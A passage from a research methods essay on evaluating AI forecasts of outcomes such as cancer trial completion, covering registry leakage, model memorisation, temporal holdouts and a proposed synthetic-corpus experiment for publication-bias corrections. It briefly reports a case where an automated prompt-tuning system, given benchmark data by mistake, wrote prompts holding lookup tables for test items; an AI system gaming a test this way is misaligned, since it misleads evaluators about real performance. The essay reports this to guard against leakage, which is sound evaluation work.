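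*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* resembles Lee's first experiment, but it forecast whether cancer trials would be completed, not whether they would succeed. It found that the registry reveals outcomes. When a trial ends, the number of patients actually enrolled replaces the planned number. Median enrolment was 296 in completed trials and 96 in those that stopped early. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment ranked the trials with an AUROC of 0.755, while planned enrolment alone was no better than chance. Testers can avoid this leak by using the first registered version of each record, which the registry keeps.

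Memory is harder to remove. Given only a trial's title and registration number, the models ranked trials about as well as they did when given the design. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial didn't help, because every model answered yes for at least 89% of trials. Asking for the exact registration number gave stronger evidence, although a model may have memorised a trial without memorising its number.

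Models may have seen a trial's outcome in training even if its results were posted recently, because the outcome may have been public for longer. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* therefore also used trials whose status became final after the models' training cutoffs. Only 43 trials had reached a final status since 1 July 2026, which is after the latest published cutoff, and nine of them had stopped early. These are far too few trials to test a correction.

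A safer approach is to record a model's forecasts for every eligible trial that is still running, then wait for the results. The tester should finalize the correction when recording the forecasts and give the model no search tools that could later find the outcomes. The wait could be years for drug trials but only weeks for many A/B tests.

Leaks can also occur while developers are designing a correction. In Dooskin's project, an automated system for improving prompts received information about the benchmark by mistake and wrote prompts containing lookup tables for the test items. Neither the model nor any system that tunes the correction should therefore have access to the final test set.

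### Imposing a known filter

Researchers could avoid the uncertainty about missing attempts by creating an artificial corpus and filtering it themselves:

1. Invent attempts in 40 fields, with base rates from 5% to 60%, and give each attempt features that affect its chance of success.
2. Write a report on every attempt in varied wording, including an effect size and standard error.
3. Delete reports at random, with different probabilities for successes and failures. The selection ratio could be 10 in some fields, 2 in others, 1 in a third group and 0.5 in a fourth, with no relation to the base rates.
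4. Train identical small models on different versions of the corpus, repeating each run with several random starting points.
5. Ask each model for the chance of success of new attempts in every field.

Comparing the versions would show where a correction succeeds or fails.

| Version of the corpus | What it would show |
|---|---|
| All reports | Whether the model can learn the base rates at all |
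| The same number deleted, regardless of outcome | The effect of having less text |
| Filtered | How much of the filter's bias the model copies |
| Filtered, plus articles describing the filter | Whether the model discounts the reports without help |
| Filtered, weighted by the true selection ratios | Whether weighting works when the ratios are right |
| Filtered, weighted by ratios from a selection model | Whether the whole chain works |

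The model trained on all the reports provides a better reference than the true base rate, because it may have errors that are unrelated to the filter. If L is a model's average log odds for a field, the share of the bias that a correction removes is

recovery = (L filtered − L corrected) / (L filtered − L full)

Suppose the model trained on the filtered corpus gives ideas a 71% chance of success and the one trained on the full corpus gives them 20%. A corrected forecast of 30% is then a recovery of 77%, while a forecast of 11% is a recovery of about 130% and overcorrects. Testers should measure recovery both when the model predicts the last word of a report and when it answers direct questions about untested ideas, since a correction may affect only one of them.

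No published study appears to have run this experiment. Chauhan calls for test corpora with known coverage of null results, but reports no experiment with one. Invented fields have the advantage that no model can have read about them. The main weakness is that small models trained on simple reports may not reason about publication bias as large models can. If the corrections worked on small models, researchers could repeat the test by further training a large model on the same invented fields.

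### Overcorrection and transfer

Testers can also check for overcorrection by applying the method to the model trained on the full corpus. A method that estimates a model's error from known outcomes should leave this model's forecasts almost unchanged, while one that always divides the odds by ten would make them far too low. Similarly, a correction should leave forecasts about the same in the fields where the ratio is 1 and raise them where it is 0.5, because failures are over-represented there. Testers need to report the error for each field, since forecasts that are too low in one field can cancel out forecasts that are too high in another.

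One can test whether a correction transfers to new fields by leaving whole fields out when estimating it, then applying it to those fields. Some of them should have unusually high or low base rates. Otherwise, a model could do well by giving every new field the average rate of the old ones. A useful correction should beat both that rule and applying one average shift to every forecast.

Both the number of excluded fields and the number of attempts matter. Five thousand attempts in two fields give precise error estimates for those fields but only two examples of transfer. With real data, testers could estimate a correction from heart disease trials and apply it unchanged to cancer trials, then repeat the test with other pairs of diseases.
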